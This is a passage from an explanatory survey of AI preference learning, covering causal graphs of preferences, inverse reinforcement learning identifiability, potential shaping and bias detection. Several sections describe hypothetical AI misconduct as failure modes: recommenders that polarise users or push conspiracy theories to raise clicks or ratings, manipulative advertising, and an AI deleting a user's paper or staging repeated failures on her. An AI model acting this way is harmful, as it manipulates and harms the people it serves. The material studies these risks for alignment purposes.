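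The method also helped on a new task. After training on three tasks that involved pushing or lifting objects, sometimes around a wall, the model ranked 66% of pairs correctly on a fourth, compared with 55% without reasons. Reasons such as keeping a firm grasp apply to several tasks, so the model can reuse what it learned about them.

In these tests, a program wrote the reasons from the known reward function, so each reason named something that affected the reward. No people took part, and human explanations are less reliable, as the interviews about kidney donation showed. If a rater says "it's more accurate" about an answer she liked for its confident tone, ReCouPLe would train the model to treat the tone as accuracy.

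### When the AI changes what people want

The graphs so far have arrows from texts to a person's choices. When someone uses an AI every day, the AI's actions may also influence her opinions and tastes, which would add another arrow to the graph, and the AI may get more reward by changing them.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse an AI's incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the AI's decision and its utility. In one example, an AI recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what interests them. A second path runs from the posts to the user's opinion and then to the clicks. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if it can raise its utility by influencing that opinion. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender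 Systems* (2021) explains that the graph can either rule out such an incentive or show that it is possible, but an analyst needs numbers to find out whether it exists.

Suppose an AI shows a woman ten posts. At first she clicks on 50% of ordinary posts and 20% of extreme ones. After three extreme posts her views shift, and she clicks on 80% of extreme posts. Ten ordinary posts get 5 clicks on average, while ten extreme posts get 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2. An AI that maximises clicks will therefore change her views, although nobody gave it a political aim. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which a reinforcement learning program learned to do this, polarising users early on so that its later recommendations would succeed more consistently.

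Everitt and colleagues show that designers can remove the incentive by rewarding the AI for predicted clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. An extreme post then earns 0.2 however her views develop, so ten of them earn 2 and the AI does better with ordinary posts. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. Designers usually train such models on past clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model's predictions would change and the AI would adapt to them, so the arrow that the designers removed from the diagram can come back through the training data.

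Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve when those preferences can change. In their example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later exposure +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, the total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three.

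Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him only if he is not a conspiracy theorist at the start. If he is, the AI would keep him one and win him back if he began to doubt. People's initial preferences can also be for a life they would dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that served his ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

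Shortening the period over which the AI adds up rewards helps in some cases. With only two exposures to plan for, the AI gains nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait brings reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows an AI to influence someone only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences that person could come to have. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. They also showed that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good, such as when the -100 is a pupil's dislike of a first piano lesson and the +100 is the pleasure of someone who has learned to play. A causal model can represent how the AI changes a person, but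 judging whether the change is an improvement requires a normative assumption.

### Learning the graph itself

In all these examples, researchers chose the variables. Several research proposals posted on AI safety forums between 2021 and 2023 suggested that an AI should find them through causal representation learning, which means discovering high-level causes, such as politeness or safety, from raw data such as pixels or words. The AI would use this technique only for human preferences and ordinary deep learning for everything else. It could also ask people for demonstrations in situations designed to separate features that usually occur together. The aim was a model that would remain accurate in new situations and that people could read. The work would start with inverse reinforcement learning in small grid worlds.

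According to the proposals themselves, the technique was immature and required a lot of computation. A preference might also be spread over several variables, which would make it hard to read or to protect from the AI's influence. Even if an AI learned what people want, it would not necessarily act on it.

One critic replied that "causal representation learning" was too vague because it covered several problems with little in common. Finding variables in raw data, finding the arrows between known variables, and predicting how an effect will carry over to a new population, for instance, are different tasks. The critic added that a problem is causal when researchers want to know about a wider range of situations than their data cover, and that no method can predict something on which there are no data. The proposer answered that value learning might still be causal, because preferences are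 unobserved and can therefore act as confounders. The medical experts are an example, though Kobalczyk and van der Schaar handle such cases by finding out who the experts are, which is a much narrower task than discovering every variable.

A causal graph needs the right variables, no matter who draws it. If raters also like clear answers, and longer answers tend to be clearer, a graph that contains only correctness and length will attribute the effect of clarity to length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any feature that affects the reward will bias the estimates. Including a feature that accompanies the real causes but isn't one of them makes the model fail when the feature and those causes no longer occur together.

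The absence of a hidden common cause is also an assumption, and the recorded choices can't confirm it. The technical answer's win rate would still be 74% if expertise had no effect and everyone preferred technical answers to questions about drug interactions. Assigning prompts to users at random would distinguish the two explanations, but people might judge answers to a stranger's question differently from answers to their own.

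Interventions on single features have limits as well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in one feature only. An editor can lengthen a correct answer by adding polite filler, but the filler also makes it duller, and nobody can make a long explanation very short without leaving something out. (The same difficulty affects tests that edit answers to see how a trained reward model responds.)

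Experiments on changes in what people want are harder still. Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with it and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe both for the same person. A company could withhold its recommender from a random group of users and compare them with the rest, but this would give only an average effect, and the users who did get the recommender would suffer any harm it revealed.

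## Which values can be recovered if people choose almost rationally?

Suppose an AI has the right causal graph, people's preferences don't change, and they choose exactly as the noisily rational model predicts. Suppose the AI can also observe them indefinitely and knows b, so it can tell how large each gap in value is. The AI still can't recover everything a person values, because people often choose an action partly for what it leads to, and the AI sees only the choice.

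For example, a woman can cook dinner or make a sandwich. She may cook because she wants the meal or because she enjoys cooking, and even ten years of watching her cook would not show which.

### One equation in two fields

The mathematics that Rawat and Rust found in both economics and computer science centres on the soft Bellman equation. It has two parts. The long-run value Q of an action a in a state s is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the state it leads to:

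Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + g × (average V of the next state)

Here g is the discount factor from exponential discounting. The value of a state combines the long-run values of all the actions available there:

V(s) = (1/b) × ln(exp(b × Q(s, a1)) + exp(b × Q(s, a2)) + ...)

The ordinary Bellman equation simply takes the largest Q. The soft version gives a slightly higher number. If dinner is worth 1 in the long run, the sandwich is worth 0.5 and b = 1, then V = ln(2.72 + 1.65) = 1.47. As b grows, V falls towards 1. The exponential choice formula then becomes:

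Prob(a in s) = exp(b × (Q(s, a) - V(s)))

Economists and computer scientists explain differently why V is higher than the value of the best action. In the economists' version, as in McFadden's, the woman has reasons the analyst can't see, and having two options makes it more likely that one will suit her that evening. In the computer scientists' version, she gets a bonus for varying her choices, measured by their entropy. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, but they show that this bonus equals the average of the hidden rewards in the economists' version.

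Both fields also face the same problem when they use the equation to infer rewards from choices. How often a person takes each action determines only the differences in Q between actions in the same state. If a model has 100 states with three actions each, the AI has to find 300 rewards. But the three probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the person's choices supply only 200 independent numbers. The missing number for each state is how good it is to be there.

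Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that her choices say nothing about these missing numbers. An analyst can pick any values for the states, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed choices:

R(s, a) = (1/b) × ln(Prob(a in s)) + V(s) - g × (average V of the next state)

Setting every V to zero leaves only the first term. The resulting reward function describes a person who never looks ahead and prefers the actions she takes more often. Rawat and Rust point out that such a function fits any behaviour perfectly.

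### Moving value from one step to another

We can turn one reward function that fits into another by potential shaping. This attaches a number P(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward of every step:

R' = R + g × P(next state) - P(current state)

Let A be the woman's kitchen at six o'clock, X the moment dinner is on the table, and Y the moment she finishes a sandwich. If g = 1 and the potential P is 5 at X and 0 everywhere else, the rewards change as follows.

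| Step | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to X: cook dinner | 0 | 5 |
| X to the end: eat dinner | 1 | -4 |
| A to Y: have a sandwich | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to the end | 0 | 0 |

Dinner still has a total of 1 and the sandwich a total of 0.5, so with b = 1 she cooks on 62% of evenings in both cases. But under the true rewards she doesn't mind cooking and enjoys the meal, so an AI with those rewards might offer to cook for her. Under the altered rewards she loves cooking and hates eating the result, so the AI would let her cook and then throw the dinner away.

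The totals stay the same because she gains the potential when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves. With g = 0.9, she would gain only 4.5 by cooking, but the 5 she loses one step later would also count as 4.5 at six o'clock.

Now suppose she knows that she will be called away as soon as dinner is ready, so the evening ends at X. Under the true rewards, cooking is worth 0 and the sandwich 0.5, so she cooks only 38% of the time. Under the altered rewards, cooking is worth 5 because she never reaches the step that subtracts the 5, and the AI would expect her to cook 99% of the time. This is why the formal definition of potential shaping requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends.

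*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a noisily rational person's choices leave only one other ambiguity. When an action can have several outcomes and the reward depends on which one happens, her choices reveal only the average reward. Suppose a restaurant seats her by the window half the time and by the toilets half the time, and her visits imply an average reward of 1. She might value the window table at 2 and the one by the toilets at 0, but values of -10 and 12 would fit her visits equally well.

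If the restaurant starts giving her the window table 90% of the time, the first pair of numbers gives an average of 1.8 and the second gives -7.8. Other pairs that fit the old visits could give any average. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that wherever the chances of the outcomes change, the learned reward function can be arbitrarily wrong about the affected action, even though it fits all the earlier behaviour.

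### When the ambiguity does little harm

Google Maps found better routes with a reward function learned from past trips, even though different reward functions can explain the same trips. For example, potential shaping could make one stretch of road 5 units better and every stretch that follows it 5 units worse without changing drivers' choices. But Google Maps only has to rank routes between two given places. Without discounting, potential shaping changes the total reward of all these routes by the same amount, the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so their ranking stays the same. If a bridge closed, the remaining routes would also keep their order.

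Rawat and Rust give two reasons for the success of a similar project with Shanghai taxis. A road leads to the same place every time, which removes the ambiguity about chance outcomes, and the researchers wanted to match the drivers' routes, not predict what they would do in new conditions. The same reasons probably apply to Google Maps. But a city planner couldn't safely use the number for a single street to judge how much drivers like it. Nor could an AI use the totals to decide which of two cafés a driver would rather visit, since the totals for routes that end in different places can change by different amounts.

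*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Finding out what a person is trying to achieve requires learning their true reward function, but if the goal is for a machine to imitate the person, any learned reward function that helps it do so is enough.

AIs that have to act in new conditions fall between these two cases. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city may mix up what drivers want with how city traffic moves, and then drive badly in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently. But they also cite economists who have shown that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. So before relying on a prediction, an analyst can check whether all the candidate reward functions give it. The candidates related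 by potential shaping give the same prediction about the closed bridge but different predictions about the interrupted dinner.

### Patience

So far the AI has known the woman's discount factor. If it doesn't, it can't infer that from her choices either, because Cao and colleagues' result holds for every discount factor that is at least 0 and less than 1. For example, if g = 0, she gives no thought to the meal. If she then gets 1 from cooking itself and 0.5 from the sandwich, she again cooks on 62% of evenings.

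Economists often just assume a value for the discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that choices can reveal it if people have accurate expectations about the results of their actions and the rewards meet certain restrictions. It helps to know, for instance, that two options give the same immediate reward, because any preference between them must then come from later rewards.

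The assumption that people have accurate expectations is also strong. Researchers who know the rewards can test it by inferring people's beliefs from their choices. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists assumed that a professional tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They could then use the directions of her serves to infer how she thought each direction affected her chances of winning.

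### Watching people in more than one environment

Interrupted dinners are hard to predict but useful as evidence. If the woman cooks on 62% of ordinary evenings and on 38% of the evenings when she expects to be called away, cooking itself must be worth 0.5 less to her than the sandwich. This rules out the altered rewards, which make cooking itself worth 4.5 more than the sandwich.

The choices of a less patient person with the same tastes would also show which rewards are the true ones. With g = 0.5, cooking is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the true rewards, the same as the sandwich, so she would cook half the time. Cooking is worth 5 - 0.5 × 4 = 3 under the altered rewards, so she would cook 92% of the time.

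Cao and colleagues prove that watching people in two environments, or with two discount factors, can determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. The rewards must be the same in both cases, and the AI must know both discount factors and how both environments work. The pair must also be "value-distinguishing", meaning that the only way to change the rewards without changing behaviour in either case is to add the same constant to every reward. In one case alone, many other changes to the rewards, each with matching changes to the values of the states, would leave behaviour the same.

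This condition fails if people's actions have no effect on what happens next. Someone who decides each morning what to wear can't change tomorrow's weather, so her choices don't reveal how much she likes rainy days, however patient she is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two environments are enough, including the case where only the discount factor differs.

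A single environment can be enough if there is a deadline. On the last day, a person's choice depends only on its immediate reward and the state she will be in at the deadline. With ten days left, it also depends on what she can do later. Observing her at different times is therefore like observing her in different environments. Cao and colleagues show that her behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant if the rewards stay the same from day to day, the AI knows the value of each state at the deadline, every state can be reached in the same number of steps, and her actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

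With limited data, the environments also need to differ enough. Suppose that in the second environment, the woman has a 1% chance of being called away before she eats. The expected value of cooking then differs between the two environments by only 1% of the meal's value. To find the meal's full value, the AI has to multiply the difference in the log odds of cooking by 100. An error of 0.1 in that difference becomes an error of 10 in the meal's value, more than enough to confuse 1 with -4. If she were certain to be called away, the error would stay at 0.1.

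### Fixing some rewards in advance

An analyst can also supply the missing numbers, one per state, by telling the AI the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this an anchor action. Suppose readers of a serial novel can stop before any chapter, and the analyst assumes that stopping is worth 0. Suppose also that b = g = 1, that 20% of readers stop before chapter 5, and that half of those who read it stop before chapter 6.

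The choice formula then gives V = -ln(Prob(stop)), so being about to start chapter 5 is worth 1.61 and being about to start chapter 6 is worth 0.69. The long-run value of reading chapter 5 is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. That includes 0.69 from what follows, so reading the chapter itself is worth about 0.7.

Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) that made this kind of assumption about readers of serial fiction. Its simulations suggested that a publisher should charge for the most engaging episodes and leave the weaker ones free, so that readers keep going. According to Rawat and Rust, the model accurately predicted how readers responded in a field experiment, which is better evidence for the assumption than a close fit to past behaviour.

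A wrong anchor can fit past behaviour just as well. Suppose chapter 5 ends on a cliffhanger, so stopping after it is worth -1 to a reader. Being about to start chapter 6 is then worth only -0.31, and reading chapter 5 must be worth about 1.7 to explain why 80% of readers do it. The stopping rates are the same with or without the cliffhanger assumption. But if the publisher resolved the cliffhanger and ended the novel with chapter 5, the version without that assumption predicts that 67% of readers would read the chapter, while the version with it predicts 84%.

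Another remedy is to limit what rewards can depend on. Potential shaping changes the reward of a step according to where the step leads, so it is usually impossible if rewards can depend only on the current state. Rawat and Rust report a test of this idea by Fu and colleagues (2018) on a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, the robot used the learned reward function to develop a new crawling gait, while a robot trained by an imitation method failed completely. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the result of every action is certain and the reward doesn't depend on the action. The second assumption would be a poor one for the woman in the kitchen, who might enjoy cooking.

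### Choosing what to ask

An AI can learn more by asking questions. If the woman compares only whole evenings that start in the same way, the AI can't rule out potential shaping, because shaping doesn't change the difference between their totals. But the AI could ask her to choose between doing nothing and cooking without eating. She would choose cooking half the time under the true rewards and 99% of the time under the altered ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between partial sequences like these determine the reward of every possible step. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in people's answers.

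The AI could also choose the environments in which it watches people. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies this approach, using the example of an experimenter who rearranges a maze and observes how the same agent behaves in each version. It covers both an experimenter who can create any environment and one with limited options.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose environments and questions together. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the answer chooses which examples to show a learner. Here the answer is a reward function, a weighted sum of a route's features, such as its length and whether it crosses lava. The teacher can demonstrate a good route, compare two routes, correct the learner's route or press an emergency stop.

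With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because a demonstrated route must be at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Comparisons narrowed them down most when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank two bad routes. But even unlimited feedback in one environment can't separate the weights of features that always occur together there, like the size and colour of the robot arm's cubes.

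The method of Larian and colleagues lists what each possible piece of feedback would reveal about the weights. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new information, then picks feedback within those environments the same way. In one test, they generated 50 small grid worlds with lava in different places and set ten aside. The learned rewards led to nearly optimal routes in those ten worlds, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to worse ones. The method needed an average of 5.5 worlds when the teacher gave demonstrations and 12 when the teacher could only press the emergency stop.

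When feedback was chosen at random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The teacher usually pressed the stop button just before the learner entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. An AI learning about rare but serious harms may therefore learn little from comparing typical cases.

The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true weights and never made a mistake. The woman in the kitchen couldn't list the weights she gives to cooking and eating, so an AI would have to choose its questions without knowing which would be informative, and she might answer some wrongly.

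## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

To recover the rewards of the woman in the kitchen, the AI had to know how she decides. Suppose it doesn't know that, but does know what she would do in every situation she could face.

Christiano posed this problem in 2015. He imagines having a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited computing power. The task is to use them to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because a real AI would have less data and computing power. He thinks it is still wide open.

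The table is already complete and predicts everything the person does. Neither more data nor a more accurate model, the usual aim in machine learning, can therefore help the AI tell which entries are mistakes. Christiano expects that describing how people fall short of their goals would be no easier than describing all of human behaviour. He also doubts that a principled theory of what the brain optimises would help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

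### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a mathematical version of the problem. They describe a person as a reward function R joined to a planner p, a behavioural model that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and false beliefs, so it can take any form. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume the AI is given her exact policy and an accurate model of her environment.

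Under these conditions, every reward function fits the dieter's behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives her 1 for catching a cold and 0 for everything else. If it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy she in fact follows, the pair predicts everything she does. The same planner works with any other reward function, which completes the proof. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

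Watching a person in a second environment can reduce the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, but it doesn't help separate her preferences from her mistakes. Her policy already covers every situation, and a planner that ignores rewards can return the action she would take in each one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly an AI could do if it acted on such a guess. They measure this by regret, which is how much less the AI's policy earns than the best policy would, according to the person's true reward function. They apply a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and others proved in 2017 for an AI with a corrupted reward signal. It shows that whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

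For example, suppose the AI must either order cake or not, and each outcome is worth between -1 and 1 to the dieter. The largest possible regret is 2, which happens if the AI orders cake worth -1 to her when going without was worth 1. If the AI orders cake with probability q, its expected regret is 2q in that case and 2(1 - q) if her values are reversed. One of these is always at least 1, so the AI can't do better in the worst case than by tossing a coin. Estimating how likely the worst case is requires a judgement about which planners and reward functions are plausible.

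The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI shows a woman a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. One explanation is that she is rational and wants the product whenever she has seen the advertisement. Another is that the advertisement didn't change what she wants but made her act against it. Both explanations predict the purchase, but an AI that adopted the first would have no reason to stop showing her manipulative advertisements.

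### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

A planner that ignores every reward seems contrived, and scientists often deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They give three contrived explanations, which they call degenerate, that are about as simple as any explanation can be.

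Suppose the dieter always eats cake when she has guests and never eats it alone.

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI serving those rewards would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
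| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing any of it |

She never makes a mistake under the indifferent or greedy planner and always makes one under the anti-greedy planner, so none of the three distinguishes the evenings she would regret from the ones she wouldn't.

To see why the degenerate explanations are so simple, suppose the shortest program for her policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running a planner on a reward function takes a short instruction of, say, 100 bits, and if the pair fits her, the result is her policy. Any pair that fits her must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, or adding the instruction would give a program for her policy shorter than the shortest one. A programmer can build each degenerate explanation by adding a few lines to her policy. If those lines take another 100 bits,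 each degenerate explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is no more than 200 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

The true explanation has a similar problem. Suppose she wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to temptation. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner describes a woman who wants to be ill but usually chooses actions that work against that goal, so she mostly looks after her health. This reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but an AI that believed it would try to make her ill.

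Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning languages in which the extra instructions are short. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since picking the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and someone could design one that encodes the true explanation as "0" and needs millions of characters for all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the general claim semi-formal. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Banning the three degenerate explanations by name wouldn't be enough either, because variants would remain, such as a planner that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

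They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give several arguments. One is that the true explanation must describe biases in great detail. In a well-known anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation would have to include the strength of the effect for each product and each person. They also argue that someone has to decide which of these effects count as biases, and that the policy alone doesn't contain those decisions. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

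These arguments leave room for doubt. The true explanation could be very complex and still be the simplest one available, if the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour happens to run her true planner on her true rewards. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a true explanation only 20 bits shorter than its rival would be about a million times more probable.

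But there is little reason to expect the true explanation to have such a lead. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a messy collection of interacting processes, and the shortest program for them may not divide into a planner and a reward function. Whether the true explanation is shorter than its reversed version could also depend on the programming language. Many engineers write programs that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and a language designed for them might make the reversed version shorter.

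Looking inside a person's mind might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, and he has been betting as though he does. She calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two aims have exactly opposite rewards, but the call fits both.

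If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. But the check works only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for that chance. A brain has no such labels, so a scientist would have to work out what each part of it represents.

### Making things fail on purpose

Christiano's table includes what a person would do after surprises that haven't happened yet, and a real AI might have to arrange some of them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when arranging such surprises can reveal a bias. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates. Before each choice, she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs, then picks the highest. The AI sees her choices but not the results.

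Suppose a woman with back pain tries stretching and walking. Stretching brings relief 80% of the time and walking 50%, but she notices relief only half the times it comes and never imagines relief that didn't come. She therefore records relief 40% of the time after stretching and 25% after walking. A second woman always notices correctly whether she got relief, but for her the true rates are 40% and 25%.

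If the two women start with the same beliefs, any sequence of choices is equally likely from either of them. They have the same chance of recording a success each time, so their beliefs develop in the same way and lead to the same choices. An AI that sees only their choices can do no better than guess which woman is biased, however long it watches. Biechy and colleagues prove this for every distortion that stays fixed whatever the user believes. If she records a share u of real successes as successes, and a share v of failures as successes too, an option with a true success rate of m appears to have a rate of

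u × m + v × (1 - m)

In the example, u = 0.5 and v = 0, and stretching still looks better than walking. But with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, stretching appears to work 40% of the time and walking 55%, so she would come to prefer walking. The AI couldn't tell from her choices alone whether she had found the better exercise. The proof assumes that the AI doesn't know how well the exercises work, so it might be able to tell if it had that information from another source.

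Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more she trusts an exercise, the more likely she is to count a failure as a success. Biechy and colleagues prove that a biased user with certain starting beliefs has some chance of choosing a worse option forever. After 1,000 rounds of a simulation with four options, biased users fell short of always choosing the best option by 17 times as much as unbiased users did.

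An AI can expose this bias by making an option fail every time. Suppose the woman starts with the belief she would have if she had seen stretching work five times and fail once, so she expects it to work 5/6 of the time, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has five successes in 22 attempts and expects 23%, so she will probably switch to walking. A user with a strong enough confirmation bias counts all 16 failures as successes, so she expects 21 in 22, or 95%, and keeps stretching.

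In the simulations, about 16 rounds were enough to identify biased users with 95% accuracy when the AI dictated which option they tried. When users chose freely and the AI made the option fail only if they picked it, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users averaged only about 10 forced failures because they soon gave up on the option.

The test doesn't expose the woman who notices only half of her relief, because she never mistakes a failure for a success and so responds to forced failures exactly as the unbiased woman does. If she sometimes made that mistake, forced failures could reveal it, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many forced failures the AI would need. They also leave open whether an AI could detect confirmation bias by watching alone, so forced failures may be unnecessary for the one bias they are known to expose.

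The AI also has to know how firmly the user held her initial beliefs. A user whose belief is equivalent to 500 successes and 100 failures also expects stretching to work 83% of the time, but sixteen failures would lower her estimate only to 81%. She would keep stretching without being biased, and the AI might misjudge her.

For a real person, 16 forced failures could mean 16 days of back pain, or false information about whether the exercise had worked. Biechy and colleagues accept that so many failures in a row would frustrate people and make them lose trust in the AI. They would prohibit made-up outcomes and allow tests only when people consent, little is at stake, and people can check the evidence. They tested no human users, so nobody knows how many failures a real person would need. Someone who had agreed to the test might also ignore the failures because she suspected they were part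 of it.

Even a successful test would depend on the normative assumption that the woman wants relief and that miscounting it is an error. If she kept stretching because she enjoys it, the AI would wrongly call her biased. Forced failures only reveal more of her policy, which the indifferent planner can also fit.

### Relying on shared judgements about mistakes

People routinely distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make. If a chess player leaves her queen undefended, most spectators will say that she blundered, not that she wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers as well. If people agree about such cases, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to write down as a program.

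According to the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, we attribute preferences to people in order to find out what would satisfy them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that we treat something as a rational agent because doing so helps us predict what it will do. If the essay is right, better predictions wouldn't show that we had attributed the right preferences.

An AI could learn from examples what people call a mistake. Its designers would then be making the normative assumption that these shared judgements are correct. That assumption seems safe for the undefended queen, but people don't always agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, from 1974, people disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational, and some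 changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, so an AI that relied on common judgement might have missed them.

### Learning biases from many tasks

An AI might need fewer human judgements if it watched the same person do many different things. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. People often underestimate how long their work will take. If an AI attributed her lateness to impatience rather than to this mistake, it might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that she could write it again.

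Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out explanations in which she plans differently each time, but she could still be working against her own rewards in every task. The AI therefore needs another assumption or more information. It could assume that she is close to optimal, or it could be told what she wanted in some of the tasks, learn from those how she plans, and then infer her rewards in the others.

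They tested both options on 12 simulated demonstrators, who moved around small grids with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. Some of the demonstrators were impatient, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and half of them also chose their moves with some randomness. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an AI would earn, on average, if it planned perfectly with the rewards it had inferred.

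| What the AI assumed about the demonstrator | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The AI with neither extra assumption best predicted what the demonstrators would do. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the AI that assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. They earned the same 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, so they probably depended very little on what each demonstrator wanted. A designer who chose between these AIs by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned the least about values.

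The AI did worse with a learned planner when the demonstrator was optimal, earning 87% when it learned the planner from known rewards, compared with 98% when an exact planner replaced the network. But when the same demonstrator chose noisily, the AI earned 91% with the learned planner and only 9% with the exact one. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between building in known biases and learning everything from data.

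The assumption that a person is close to optimal is normative, because it treats most of what she does as serving her values. Christiano thinks a similar assumption is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. It would also be risky to assume this of the dieter, who may give in to temptation on most evenings.

Knowing the rewards for some tasks helps only if those rewards are correct. In the simulations, the researchers set the rewards themselves. With real people, someone would have to decide what each person wanted in those tasks, which would introduce a normative assumption before the AI had learned anything. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may have different biases in different kinds of task. The student might underestimate how long it takes to write a paper but not how long it takes to drive home.

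Resource rationality would give the AI a planner without examples of known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it might explain many biases as efficient in the environments where people evolved, but they object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is false.

### Asking people what they want

If the dieter tells the AI that she wishes she hadn't eaten the cake, that doesn't settle what she wants, because speaking is also behaviour. Christiano's table already includes her answer to every question, and a planner can explain her words as easily as her eating. She may regret the cake, or she may say she does because people on diets are supposed to. To treat her words as better evidence of her values than her eating, the AI needs the normative assumption that people mean what they say about what they want.

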